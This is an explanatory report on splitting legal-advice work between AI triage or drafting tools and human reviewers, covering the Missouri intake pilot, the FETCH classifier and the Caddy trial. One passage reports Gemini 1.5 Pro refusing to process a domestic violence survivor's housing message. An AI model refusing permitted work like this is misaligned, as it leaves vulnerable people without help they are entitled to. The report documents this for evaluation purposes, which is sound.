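# Dividing work between AI triage and human reviewers in legal and religious advice

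## How an advice service works and where a machine can enter it

An advice service takes a question from a member of the public, works out which rules apply, and explains the person's position and options. Charities do this for free on debt, benefits, housing and immigration, and law firms do it for a fee. Fatwa services do it for Muslims who want to know what Islamic law requires of them. A fatwa is a non-binding opinion in answer to such a question, and a mufti is a scholar qualified to issue one. Services of all three kinds now use software to sort incoming questions or write first answers, often alongside a person qualified to give the advice.

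The usual reason is that services have too few advisers for the number of people who ask for help. In Britain, demand for free advice in 2024–25 was 40% above the 2018–2022 average, and the average service needed three more advisers, according to AdviceUK's *Staff shortages undermine access to life-saving free, independent advice* (2025). AdviceUK is a membership network that campaigns for funding, and the 40% figure is based on cases opened in its own case-management software, so part of the rise could come from more agencies using the software. Other figures also suggest a shortage, though. In AdviceUK's 2026 survey of nearly 200 members, 48% had cut services in the past year and 72% had staff working unpaid overtime. Law Gazette reported that enquiries at Central England Law Centre, the country's largest law centre, rose 25% between 2023 and 2025, and that the number of people turned away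 rose 10.5%.

In the United States, the Legal Services Corporation (LSC) distributes federal money to legal aid organisations. These organisations turn away 49% of eligible applicants, or 1.8 million people a year, according to LSC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. Law360's *LSC Decries House Subcommittee's Proposed Budget Cut* traces the "nearly half" figure to a 2022 study.

People who could check a machine's work are also scarce. Only 27% of British advisers reported having an advice-specific qualification in 2025, and managers often end up doing frontline work, according to Legal Futures' *Advice agencies call for national strategies to tackle "workforce crisis"*.

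### One tenant's question, stage by stage

Suppose a tenant in England writes to a housing charity on a Wednesday. She rents from a private landlord at £900 a month. The landlord gave her notice in June 2026, when she owed three months' rent. She has kept up with the rent since then and paid back £450, so she now owes £2,250, or two and a half months' rent. The court hearing is on Monday, five days away. Her message opens with "an eviction notice" and mentions the hearing near the end.

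Intake is the first contact, in which the service learns who is asking, what about, and whether it can help. It relies mostly on simple facts and fixed rules. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025) reports that intake workers at the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, in California, apply more than 30 rules on matters such as income, immigration status and place of residence, and that an interview takes 20 to 30 minutes. In the tenant's case, intake also has to establish which document she has. The British government's page *Eviction court hearings* uses "eviction notice" for the document sent after a judge has ordered possession and the court has issued a warrant. She uses the term for her landlord's notice from June, which comes much earlier in the process.

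Triage means sorting questions by subject, urgency and difficulty, and deciding where each goes. It needs few facts, and the most important one here is the date of the hearing, which can be hard to spot. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), a UK survey, found that about one in six people with a legal problem had used a chatbot for help with it. Some of them then bring the chatbot's work to an adviser. In CPAG's *Understanding the impact of AI in the advice sector* (2026), a webinar for UK advice workers, Baljit Badesha, director of Nucleus Legal Advice, described very long emails written with ChatGPT, "with everything thrown in", which his staff have to take apart before they can decide who should deal with them.

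In the fact-finding interview, the adviser asks the tenant who her landlord is, when the notice came, what she owed that day and what she will owe on Monday, whether the landlord protected her deposit, and whether she is waiting for a benefit payment. Any of these facts could decide the case, and she has no reason to know that. Software can take the notes at this stage, as Nucleus's transcription tool does. Lindsey Poole, director of the Advice Services Alliance, said on the same panel that advisers check their own reasoning as they write up a case, and she worried that they might lose this habit if software takes the notes.

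Research means finding the rules in force for those facts. A landlord has to rely on a legal reason, or "ground", and tenants find ground 8 the hardest to defend against. If the arrears reach a set threshold on both the day of the notice and the day of the hearing, the judge must order possession, whatever the tenant's circumstances. For monthly tenancies the threshold was two months' rent. It rose to three months for private tenants on 1 May 2026 (Shelter, *What the Renters' Rights Act means for rent arrears evictions*, 2026), but the old figure still applies to notices given before that date. The tenant got her notice in June and owes two and a half months' rent, so ground 8 fails. The landlord can still use grounds 10 and 11, which allow the judge to let her stay on terms. If the notice had come in April, she would need to get her arrears below £1,800 by Monday, by paying a little over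 £450 in five days.

Drafting turns the rule and the facts into a recommendation, which takes judgement about what she can realistically do. She should go to the hearing with proof of her income and payments, and offer a repayment plan. She should arrive at least half an hour early and ask the usher for the legal aid adviser, as the government recommends in *Notices of possession served from 1 May 2026*. A recommendation written by software remains a draft answer until somebody qualified approves it.

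Unlike most of the earlier stages, approval requires authority. The reviewer, a person qualified to give the advice, checks the draft, corrects or rejects it if necessary, and takes responsibility for what goes out. The Welsh Government's *Information and Advice Quality Framework* requires services to have a suitably qualified person review casework. Some services publish an approval rate, the share of drafts that their reviewers pass. This can differ from the share of drafts that are correct, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias).

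The answer then has to reach the tenant before Monday, in words she can act on. Badesha said many of Nucleus's clients struggle with reading or with English and want to talk to someone face to face. Follow-up means finding out what the judge ordered, recording the next dates and, if the advice was wrong, telling the tenant and correcting it.

### A missed date and a wrong rule

Suppose the triage software labels her message "housing, rent arrears" and puts it in the ordinary queue, where replies take a week. This is a false negative, an urgent question that was not marked as urgent. On Monday she stays at home, waiting for the charity to write back. If a tenant does not attend the hearing, the judge will very likely decide that she loses her home, according to *Eviction court hearings*. She then has 21 days to file an appeal, which she can win only by showing that the judge made mistakes.

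A careful reviewer later in the process can't help here, because nothing reaches the reviewer in time. Free legal advice and representation are generally available at court on the day, so a single line telling her to turn up would have been enough to get her a lawyer's help.

Suppose instead that triage works and the draft is wrong. It applies the old threshold and says that the judge must order possession because she owes more than two months' rent. If the draft is sent to her, she may reasonably conclude that there is no point in attending the hearing, and lose a home she had a fair chance of keeping. This time, though, a reviewer can catch the error before she reads the draft. The reviewer has to know that the rule changed in May and look up the date of the notice, even though a draft that omits the date will still read well.

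### Language models, retrieval and hallucination

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It answers a question by producing one fragment at a time, each based on all the text before it. The same model can sort messages, summarise an interview or write a letter. The basic procedure does not look up the law. If most of the text the model learned from gives the arrears threshold as two months, the model will probably answer two months.

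Retrieval-augmented generation is the common remedy. The service chooses a set of documents, such as its own guidance pages. When a question comes in, a search program scores passages from those documents by the words they share with the question or by how close they are to it in meaning. The language model then receives the question with the few highest-scoring passages and answers from them. Staff can update the documents without retraining the model, and a reviewer can check the answer against the passages.

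A hallucination is a false statement or invented source that a language model presents as fact. Retrieval makes hallucinations less common but does not eliminate them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, notes that the fetched passages may be on the right topic but lack the necessary fact, or may contradict one another. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight systems on 317 questions about EU data protection law and a national civil code. The share of answers containing at least one claim that the reference material did not support ranged from 8% to 48%, depending on the system and the body of law.

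The best system on the data protection questions used GPT-5. Only 1.5% of its claims failed, but its answers averaged about 18 claims each, and one answer in five contained a failed claim. Such errors are hard for a reviewer to catch because the wrong claim sits among many correct ones. GPT-5 is no longer a current model, so newer systems may do better.

Das and colleagues also found that questions resting on a false assumption were particularly likely to produce hallucinations. The benchmark contained only 13 such questions, but the problem appeared again in a separate set of 142 questions that legal experts wrote. People in trouble often ask questions like these. The tenant might write: "I owe more than two months, so the judge has to evict me. How long do I get to pack?"

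An answer can also match its source and still be wrong. *CiteGuard-RAG* (2026), which tests a question-answering system on housing law, reports the rate of answers that the retrieved evidence does not support separately from the broader rate of wrong answers. For example, BriefYourMarket's *Section 21 abolished*, a property newsletter about the new rules, still gives the threshold as two months. A system that retrieved that passage would give a tenant wrong advice with an accurate citation, and a reviewer who checked only whether the citation matched would approve it.

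### Information and advice

The Welsh Government distinguishes between information, guidance and advice. Information tells people about rights and services and leaves the next step to them. Guidance sets out the options without recommending one. In advice, the adviser diagnoses the problem, decides how the law applies to the client's circumstances and identifies the deadlines for acting. A leaflet giving the three-month threshold is information, while telling the tenant that ground 8 fails in her case and that she should go to court on Monday is advice.

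Under the Welsh framework, a provider of information is liable for its accuracy but not for what the reader decides to do with it, while a provider of advice is liable for whether the recommendation suits the client. The Scottish Government's *Scottish National Standards for Information and Advice Providers* (2009) notes that only lawyers can do some of the later work, such as certain kinds of representation in court. In some jurisdictions, giving any legal advice without a licence counts as unauthorised practice of law.

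The Welsh Government acknowledges that the boundary between information and advice can be a grey area, and chatbots blur it further. Unlike a leaflet, which is the same for everyone, a chatbot can use a tenant's notice date and arrears to produce a reply about her own case. Such a reply is hard to distinguish from advice, even with a disclaimer.

Religious questions have a similar boundary. Muslim jurists generally excuse a sick person from the Ramadan fast and expect them to make up the days later. Anyone with a reliable book can report that rule. Telling a woman with diabetes whether she may skip tomorrow's fast means applying it, and the answer depends on how ill she is, what her doctor advises and whether she is ever likely to be well enough to make up the days. A mufti would ask about these before answering.

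### Five ways to divide the work

Services have settled on different places for the qualified person to stand. Five arrangements cover the cases, and the tenant fares differently under each.

| Arrangement | What the machine does | When a qualified person looks | What this means for the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine sorts and people answer | Labels each question and sends it to a queue | When writing the answer | She gets an adviser's answer, if the label gets her to one before Monday |
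| Review before sending | Writes a draft answer | Before anyone uses the draft | The reviewer can catch the old threshold, if there is time to check |
| Referral | Answers some questions and passes on the rest | Only when the machine passes a question on | Everything depends on whether a hearing date triggers the handover |
| Sampling | Writes the answers | For a share of answers, often after they have gone out | A check may find the error after the hearing, in time for the next tenant |
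| The machine answers alone | Writes and sends every answer | Never | She has to spot the error herself |

A service can use one arrangement for sorting and another for drafting. It can also leave the intake interview to the machine, as Stanford students proposed in their prototype for San Bernardino. Their chatbot would interview the tenant, apply fixed rules to clear-cut matters such as income, and send staff a summary with urgent points flagged. Staff would decide whether to take the case and would give all the legal advice. If eligibility was unclear, the chatbot would flag the case for human review instead of turning the applicant away. This would protect applicants from wrongful refusal, but the service would need another safeguard for cases where the application goes through smoothly and the summary omits the hearing date.

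## Sorting applicants for legal aid: the Missouri pilot and the FETCH classifier

Four legal aid programmes in Missouri have used an arrangement like San Bernardino's with real tenants. *Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024) describes a web tool that people with housing problems can use to find out whether they are likely to qualify for a free lawyer, before they spend hours in a telephone queue. The tool is on a self-help website, and callers on hold hear a message recommending it. It takes about five minutes to use.

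Some eligibility rules have definite answers, such as whether the applicant lives in the area a programme serves, and the developers wrote these in code. Each programme also has its own priorities, which can change from week to week as grants start and end, and which use vague criteria such as how severe a repair problem is. These would be hard to keep up to date in code, so the developers stored each programme's written intake rules as unedited plain text and had a language model apply them.

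The tenant answers the fixed questions and then describes her problem in her own words, leaving out anything that identifies her. The software sends her description and the local programme's rules to GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model must classify her as qualifying or not qualifying, or generate a follow-up question, up to a maximum of ten. At the end she sees a hedged verdict ("you probably qualify"), a warning that the AI can be wrong, and the phone number of the programme, whose staff still do the full intake.

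Early versions sometimes gave advice, such as suggesting that a tenant work things out with her landlord. The developers stopped this by telling the model that its only task was to check the minimum criteria. By April 2025 the tool had been live for about six weeks and cost around five cents per use, according to Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Can LLMs help streamline legal aid intake?* (2025).

### Precision, recall and F1

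A screener can encourage someone whom the programme will not take, or discourage someone whom it would have taken. Precision and recall measure these errors separately. Precision is the share of people marked as eligible who really are eligible. Recall is the share of eligible people whom the screener marks as eligible, so every false negative lowers it. F1 combines the two in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

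F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average does. If 40% of applicants were eligible, a screener that accepted every applicant would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.40, and its F1 would be 0.57.

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 400 of them are eligible. A generous screener with a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.75 encourages 380 of the 400 and wrongly discourages the other 20. Those 380 make up 75% of everyone it encourages, so it encourages about 507 people in all, including 127 whom the programme will turn down. A strict screener has a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.95.

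| | Generous screener | Strict screener |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Eligible people it encourages | 380 | 300 |
| Eligible people it wrongly discourages | 20 | 100 |
| Ineligible people it wrongly encourages | 127 | 16 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Share of all 1,000 it gets right | 85% | 88% |

F1 weights precision and recall equally, so swapping their values leaves the score unchanged. The strict screener even scores higher on plain accuracy, although it discourages five times as many eligible people.

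The generous screener sends 111 more ineligible people to the telephone queue, and interviewing them at San Bernardino's 20 to 30 minutes each would take 37 to 55 hours of staff time. It also tells 80 more eligible people to call. For each of them, staff would spend roughly half an hour to 40 minutes interviewing ineligible people. That seems worthwhile when the eligible person may be facing eviction, although in an overloaded service it makes others wait longer.

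### What the 2024 test found

Steenhuis and Westermann tested eight models on 16 tenant scenarios, which they generated with ChatGPT and then edited. They paired each scenario with the rules of each of three programmes, which gave 48 cases. By their own reading of the rules, the right first response was to accept in 18 cases, deny in 25 and ask a question in five. They calculated precision, recall and F1 for each type of response and averaged them, giving more weight to the more common responses.

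GPT-4-turbo had the highest F1 score, 0.82, and the other seven models scored between 0.56 and 0.69. The researchers had refined their instructions on GPT-4-turbo, which probably explains part of its lead. All eight models are now well out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

Across all 384 results, the models asked 83 needless questions, wrongly accepted 49 cases and wrongly denied three. Steenhuis and Westermann concluded that even the worst performers could be seen as safe for screening, since they tended to ask or accept when the answer was unclear. Judging by the published precision figures, though, GPT-4-turbo made one of the three wrong denials and GPT-4o-mini made the other two. These two models had the highest F1 scores, so a programme that chose its model by F1 would have picked one that made the error its designers most wanted to avoid. The other six models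 wrongly denied nobody, and scored lower largely because they kept asking questions when the answer was clearly no.

GPT-4-turbo wrongly denied one of the 18 eligible cases. With so few cases, the true rate of wrongful denials could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 25%.

The model's answers differed from the researchers' in nine cases, two of which were the researchers' mistakes. They had marked a Kansas City tenant with a support animal as ineligible, and the model's follow-up question led them to notice that the local programme accepts people at risk of eviction even before a court case starts. In another case the rules were ambiguous. The rest were the model's errors. In one, it missed that "I need help fighting this in court" might mean the court had already set a trial date, a hint that a screener needs to catch when a tenant's hearing is days away.

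A managing attorney at one of the programmes also read 11 longer test conversations and judged the result correct in 73% of them. The attorney found that 63% lacked follow-up questions that would have improved the intake, but still gave the tool full marks for overall satisfaction. The researchers suggest that the attorney wanted enough detail to decide whether to take the case, which is more than the tool needed to decide whether the person should call.

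In this study's original results, GPT-4-turbo had a precision of 0.84 on acceptances alone and got 81% of all the cases right. Stanford Legal Design Lab later reported that the models predicted acceptance or rejection with "84% precision", and its San Bernardino report changed this to 84% accuracy.

Later tests suggest the same, though they are also small. Students at Stanford's Legal Design Lab ran their San Bernardino prototype on 16 scenarios. It agreed with experts on eligibility about 90% of the time and turned away no eligible clients, but it overlooked secondary problems, such as mould in the home of a tenant facing eviction. Early versions sometimes failed to ask about court papers or a hearing date until the students added instructions to do so.

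Language models seem particularly weak at applying complicated rules. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared eight models with a system that applies formally coded rules, on eligibility questions that included UK naturalisation. It linked the models' failures to long chains of exceptions that qualify one another, and found no general weakness in legal reasoning. The researchers built the coded system themselves, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. If it holds up, it supports coding the complicated rules by hand and using a model to interpret the applicant's account. Someone then has to maintain the code, because eligibility rules often change without notice, as *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) notes in a study of welfare benefits.

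### FETCH: a vote among cheap models

The Missouri tool deals only with housing, but general services have to triage legal problems of every kind. The Oregon State Bar, the state's professional body for lawyers, handles about 100,000 enquiries a year from people looking for a lawyer. Virginia Legal Aid Society takes about 18,000 calls a year with seven paralegals and two attorneys, and callers wait up to two hours, according to Paladin's *Triage, Referral, and Intake the AI Way*. Asking people to choose a category themselves works badly, since someone whose disability benefits claim has failed, for example, is unlikely to look under "administrative law".

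In *That's So FETCH*, Steenhuis (2025) describes a classifier he built with both organisations. It gives the applicant's message and a list of 244 legal categories to three inexpensive language models, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small. A keyword search and Spot, an older machine-learning classifier, add their own labels. A label's score is the combined weight of the classifiers that chose it, and classifiers that did better on a 20-message trial carry more weight. The applicant sees the two labels with the highest scores.

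If the vote is too uncertain, each language model drafts three follow-up questions. Another model merges the duplicates, the applicant answers up to three questions, and the classifiers vote again. For example, when an applicant wrote "I am getting kicked out", FETCH asked questions to find out whether the person was facing an eviction or some other civil matter.

Steenhuis tested the vote on 419 real messages to the Oregon State Bar, which its staff had already labelled in the course of their work. He gave full credit if either of FETCH's two labels matched the staff's label and half credit if only the broad heading matched. FETCH scored 97.37% and GPT-5 alone scored 96.66%, a gap that he says is probably not statistically significant. The three cheap models each scored between 87% and 88%. Voting helps because the models tend to mislabel different messages.

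These scores slightly overstate the system's accuracy. For about 300 of the 419 messages, staff had recorded only one of 15 broad headings, so most of the test measured whether FETCH could find the right heading in two tries. Steenhuis says the findings are strongest at the level of these broad headings. He did not measure how often staff make mistakes or whether applicants got help faster.

The savings are also small for a bar association. He estimates that 100,000 enquiries a year would cost Oregon about $327 with GPT-5 and about a third of that with FETCH, a difference of roughly $200. The cheaper models do respond faster.

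Steenhuis classed only two of FETCH's 11 errors as clear mistakes by the software, and attributed most of the others to staff mislabelling or ambiguous messages. In one of the 11, a person wrote about harassment and stalking by a neighbour, including an incident with bear spray. Staff filed this under real estate, as a neighbour dispute, while FETCH filed it under general litigation, as a neighbour dispute and a personal injury. Steenhuis reasonably counts the labels as near-synonyms, but neither shows that the writer may be in danger. Like the tenant filed under rent arrears, this person could be labelled correctly and still wait in an ordinary queue.

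### Writing good questions is harder

In the 2025 study, Steenhuis tried the follow-up questions on only three messages. Steenhuis and Harvey (2026) examined them more thoroughly in *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*. Seven Oregon State Bar staff members tried an early version and complained of legal jargon, duplicate questions and questions the applicant had already answered. The researchers rewrote FETCH's instructions twice, first to stress plain language and then to add word substitutions and examples of bad questions.

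They then had GPT-5-nano grade the questions for 416 messages on relevance and readability. The pass rate rose from 83.9% after the first rewrite to 89.9% after the second. An experienced intake attorney who compared 146 pairs of question sets preferred the first version 79 times and the second 64 times, was undecided on three, and said that most of the time she liked neither. A split of 79 to 64 could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the second rewrite made the questions worse, but it doesn't support the conclusion that they improved either. GPT-5-nano had also helped to write the questions it was grading, and the second set of instructions closely tracked the grading criteria, which may explain part of the gap between its grades and the attorney's preferences. Having only one human rater limits what the comparison can show.

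Cheap models were good enough to pick a label from a list but not to write questions that a worried person could understand. The researchers replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5 for writing and merging questions, at a projected cost of $300 a year. Oregon's staff told them that the questions were now more readable and relevant, although nobody has yet compared the old and new questions directly.

To test whether FETCH's questions drew out useful facts, the researchers wrote 200 scenarios with the help of another model, and an attorney reviewed them. Each had an opening message and a hidden fact that should change the category. For example, someone might write that they had hurt their knee but leave out that it happened while they were stocking shelves at work. If the hidden fact was a relevant answer to one of FETCH's questions, the test software supplied the fact and FETCH classified the case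 again.

FETCH asked such a question in 138 of the 200 scenarios, or 69%. The extra information corrected 18 wrong classifications and made four correct ones wrong. FETCH's final classification was correct given the hidden fact in 90 scenarios. The scenarios were deliberately tricky, which makes the test harsh, but the simulated applicants always answered, while real ones may misunderstand a question or prefer not to answer it.

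Results varied widely by subject:

| What the hidden fact should distinguish | FETCH asked a question that drew it out | FETCH then reached the expected category |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant or landlord | 19 of 20 | 18 of 19 |
| Workplace injury or other injury | 19 of 20 | 5 of 19 |
| Criminal case or restraining order | 19 of 20 | 3 of 19 |
| Employment dispute or administrative hearing | 4 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
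| Separation or domestic violence | 2 of 20 | 2 of 2 |

In the employment cases, FETCH kept the same label even when the applicant said outright that a state agency had scheduled a hearing. Some of these mistakes matter less because the applicant might still reach a lawyer who could help, but the domestic violence result is more serious.

### Refusals, emergencies and safety screening

In one of the domestic violence scenarios, a person asks how to separate from a partner after many disagreements but does not mention that the partner has cut off access to their bank account. FETCH labels the message as a separation, which is correct but incomplete. In 18 of 20 such cases, it asked no question that would have revealed the abuse.

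FETCH can ask about danger when the message contains a clue. In the 2025 study, after an applicant mentioned "a domestic situation" involving a baby, it asked whether anyone was at risk now. San Bernardino's prototype is similarly instructed to ask about safety if the client mentions domestic violence. But many people will not mention it. Steenhuis and Harvey note that experts in family law intake therefore recommend asking everybody, but nobody had programmed FETCH to do this. Steenhuis and Harvey are considering a fixed set of screening questions for certain kinds of case, carefully worded because questions about abuse can distress people.

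Applicants could answer those fixed questions through software, and some may find typing an answer easier than saying it to a stranger. Intake staff should still decide what to ask, see every worrying answer promptly and make the next contact. They should also follow up when someone leaves the questions blank. San Bernardino's students set a target of alerting a person in every case with signs of self-harm or immediate danger. The prototype did so in the one test conversation they describe, but one test is too few to estimate how often it would fail.

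Emergencies and threats are also hard to automate because filters that block violent language block people reporting violence too. In the Missouri test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to process a message from a domestic violence survivor whose landlord would not renew her lease. Steenhuis saw no such refusals in the FETCH study, so the problem may have eased. Steenhuis and Harvey considered adding a filter for threatening messages but held back, partly because they feared excluding survivors and partly because someone who has been violent is still entitled to a lawyer. Sending these messages to a trained person avoids the choice between ignoring and blocking them.

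Staff should also remain responsible for refusing applicants, including deciding that somebody has no legal problem. One of the two researchers recalls an intake from their first weeks as an attorney, with a woman who swore that somebody was harming her with a voodoo doll. After enough questions, it emerged that a housemate was threatening her with violence, and she got a restraining order. FETCH can classify a message as describing no legal problem, but Steenhuis had only 19 such messages to test it on, too few for a proper analysis. Applicants it screens out can phone a member of staff, and the live tool shows a phone number on every screen, which is a useful safeguard for people willing to try again.

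### Whether an estimate can turn people away

The Missouri tool makes a prediction but does not reject anyone, and tenants can still call whatever the result. Its developers can fairly say that staff still make the decision.

The tool saves time only if people act on its predictions, which weakens this defence. If everyone who read that they probably did not qualify joined the queue anyway, the queue would be as long as before. For the tool to work as intended, some of them must give up, and some of those who do will be eligible. For these eligible people, the estimate has the same effect as a refusal, except that no staff member has seen their case or knows it existed. Legal aid programmes already seem to understand this risk. They rarely publish their intake rules, partly because they worry that people will misread them and wrongly rule themselves out.

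There is also some evidence that people change their answers when they expect to be rejected. *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) describes a student prototype that interviewed callers to a housing hotline and could tell them at the end that they did not qualify. In tests, callers who sensed a rejection coming began to give false information to pass. The team replaced the rejection with a tentative flag for staff to review. The prototype was not ready for the public, and lying to get through is different from giving up. Still, the tests suggest that people treat a machine's opinion on eligibility as deciding whether they get help, whatever its designers call it.

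Long waits also keep people from getting help, and many callers to that hotline hang up before anyone answers. A tenant who learns in five minutes that a programme will not take her case can spend the next two hours looking for help elsewhere. *Missouri Tenant Help* directs people without a lawyer to a site that can produce a document to file in their eviction case. Withholding all estimates would protect some eligible people from bad ones, but it would also leave many ineligible people on hold for a programme that will not take their case.

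A better compromise is to let the software give encouraging answers and send the discouraging ones to staff. An ineligible person who is told she probably qualifies loses some time calling, but an eligible person who is told she probably doesn't can lose her only chance of a lawyer, so a member of staff should look at her case before she gets that answer. Mid-Missouri Legal Services, one of the four programmes, has since built an intake form in which applicants can correct the software's reading of their problem. The software may also check eligibility. Paladin reports that it does, but according to Citizen Portal's *Mid Missouri Legal Services uses AI to classify online intake* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a talk by the programme's director, applicants can opt out of the AI and are told that it will not affect eligibility decisions.

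Neither the 2024 study nor Stanford's account of the pilot reports how many people in Missouri gave up after a discouraging estimate, or how many of those were eligible. A programme could estimate the share who were eligible with fairly little staff time by contacting a random 100 of them and doing a full intake for each. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the generous screener discourages 493 people, 20 of them eligible, so staff would expect to find about four eligible people among the 100. With the strict screener, they would expect about 15.

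## Drafts checked by a supervisor: Caddy at Citizens Advice

Caddy drafts answers for advisers at Citizens Advice, a network of about 250 independent local charities in England and Wales. The charity covering Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford, in Greater Manchester, built a prototype in about four weeks and then spent a year on a sturdier version, according to SCVO's *Building Caddy*, an account of a talk by Stuart Pearson, the charity's head of innovation. It worked with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a British government unit that builds software for public services. Two centres in Greater Manchester were starting to use the tool in July 2024, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI and Citizens Advice develop AI assistant*.

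The charity wanted to reduce its supervisors' workload. Trainees with a difficult case used to message a supervisor, who worked out the legal issues and suggested what to do. Supervisors were getting more of these messages than they could handle, so clients waited longer, according to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, which summarises another talk by Pearson, in March 2025.

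### From the adviser's question to the client

Suppose the tenant facing eviction phones Citizens Advice. In Caddy's original design, her question goes through six steps:

1. The adviser interviews her and types a question into Caddy, which runs inside the office's usual chat program.
2. Caddy identifies the subject and searches approved sources, such as GOV.UK and AdviserNet, Citizens Advice's own guidance for advisers.
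3. A language model writes a draft answer from the passages it retrieves, with links to them. In March 2025 the model was Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic.
4. A supervisor reads the draft, types any corrections or extra context into a box, and approves or rejects it with a thumbs up or thumbs down.
5. The adviser receives the approved answer with the supervisor's additions. If the supervisor rejects the draft, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments.
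6. The adviser explains the answer to the tenant in words that suit her.

Caddy does the research and writes the first draft, while people handle the interview, the approval and the conversation with the client. A supervisor reviews each draft before it is sent and is responsible for its content.

The supervisor still depends on the adviser's question. If the adviser leaves out the date of the tenant's notice, neither Caddy nor the supervisor can determine which arrears threshold applies. Stanford Law School reports that vague questions produced worse drafts in the pilot. The team planned to train advisers to write better questions and to have Caddy ask follow-up questions.

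The software also does not check whether a supervisor is qualified. According to *Introducing Caddy*, the project's technical guide, any supervisor can give another user the same powers by typing a command. Each office must therefore decide who is competent to approve answers and on which subjects.

Citizens Advice requires that advisers know when information comes from AI, but clients may not know. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Sky News that callers "won't know" that the person helping them is using AI.

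### What the trial measured

i.AI tested Caddy in a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool and who works without it. The results come from more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*.

| Published result | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 80% of drafts were good enough to pass to advisers without revision | Supervisors' judgement of the drafts |
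| Advisers usually had a checked answer within about four minutes | Time from question to answer |
| Advisers with Caddy were about twice as likely as the control group to say they felt confident in their advice | Advisers' own reports |
| They were one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem | Advisers' own reports |

The last two results are weaker evidence than one might expect from a randomised trial. Advisers knew whether they had Caddy, and people may well rate a new tool generously when their employer is keen on it. An adviser can also feel confident about a wrong answer, and may believe a problem is resolved even though the client later loses in court.

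Some of these qualifications disappeared as the results circulated. *Caddy*, a government project summary, says advisers were more likely "to resolve client issues" but doesn't mention that this was their own view. i.AI's web page *Building better frontline services* says Caddy "doubled the confidence advisers had". But a rise in the share of advisers who felt confident, for example from 40% to 80%, would not mean that each adviser became twice as confident. i.AI's summaries give only the ratio, so the real shares could be much lower or higher.

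The summaries also leave out the size of the control group and whether i.AI randomised advisers, calls or whole offices. The initial rollout covered only six offices, and calls in one office share the same supervisors and similar clients. If i.AI assigned whole offices to use Caddy or not, 1,000 calls would be much weaker evidence than 1,000 independent calls. A full evaluation report would settle the question, but in June 2026 i.AI's list of publications, *Insights*, included only a blog post on Caddy, alongside evaluation reports on several other tools.

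A trial can instead measure what happens to clients. The Centre for Homelessness Impact is running a randomised trial of a chatbot that gives housing advice. It will test whether the chatbot reduces the number of people whom councils have a legal duty to help with homelessness, an outcome that does not depend on whether anyone likes the chatbot.

### Ten minutes, eight minutes and four

The published time savings differ. Stanford Law School reports that response times fell from ten minutes to four and calls this a 50% drop, although it is 60%. i.AI's claim that Caddy halved response times may be a rounded version of the same result. *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (Baker, 2025), a Sky News report, instead gives the average length of a phone call, which fell from eight minutes to four.

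Both measures could be right, but they are very unlikely to describe the same calls. A client who waits on the line for four minutes while Caddy drafts an answer and a supervisor checks it would have no time to talk in a four-minute call. The average may include many short calls in which the adviser didn't use Caddy, or Sky News may have mistaken response time for call length. The fall from ten minutes to four is the safer figure because i.AI also puts the time for a checked answer at about four minutes.

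Neither figure measures how long supervisors worked. A four-minute response might include three minutes in a queue and one minute of the supervisor's attention. The adviser and the client benefit from a faster answer either way, but the charity wanted to relieve its supervisors, and nobody has published how much of their time Caddy saves. Stanford Law School's suggestion that the faster responses would allow Citizens Advice to help "tens of thousands more clients" is therefore a projection.

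### Why the approval rate is not accuracy

Stanford Law School treats the 80% approval rate as a measure of accuracy, writing that Caddy "provided correct answers 8 out of 10 times". But supervisors sometimes pass a wrong draft, and they sometimes revise a correct one because it is unclear or leaves out something useful. Two offices with the same approval rate could have quite different results. In this invented example, each office handles 100 drafts:

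| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts that supervisors pass | 75 | 70 |
| Correct drafts that supervisors improve | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong drafts that supervisors correct | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong drafts that supervisors pass | 5 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the drafts | 85% | 70% |

Office B's advisers give out twice as many wrong answers, but its approval rate doesn't show this. A supervisor in a hurry could raise the approval rate by checking less.

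Measuring accuracy requires a judgement that doesn't start from the machine's draft, and i.AI has obtained such judgements for other tools. To test Consult, which sorts replies to public consultations by theme, it had experts review more than 2,000 replies by hand and compared the results. It also tested Medguard, a system for spotting unsafe prescriptions, on 277 cases that experts had reviewed. Medguard detected every known prescribing problem, but it found all the relevant issues and recommended the right action in only 46.9% of cases, mostly because it reasoned poorly about the individual patient. Caddy might do better or worse on its own task, but the Medguard result shows that a system can seem excellent on one measure and mediocre on a stricter one. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes another tool whose answers people scored by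 hand.

Citizens Advice could do something similar. It could pick 200 approved answers at random, ask supervisors who have not seen the drafts to answer the original questions, and compare the two sets of answers. At ten minutes a question, this would take only about 33 hours of supervisors' time.

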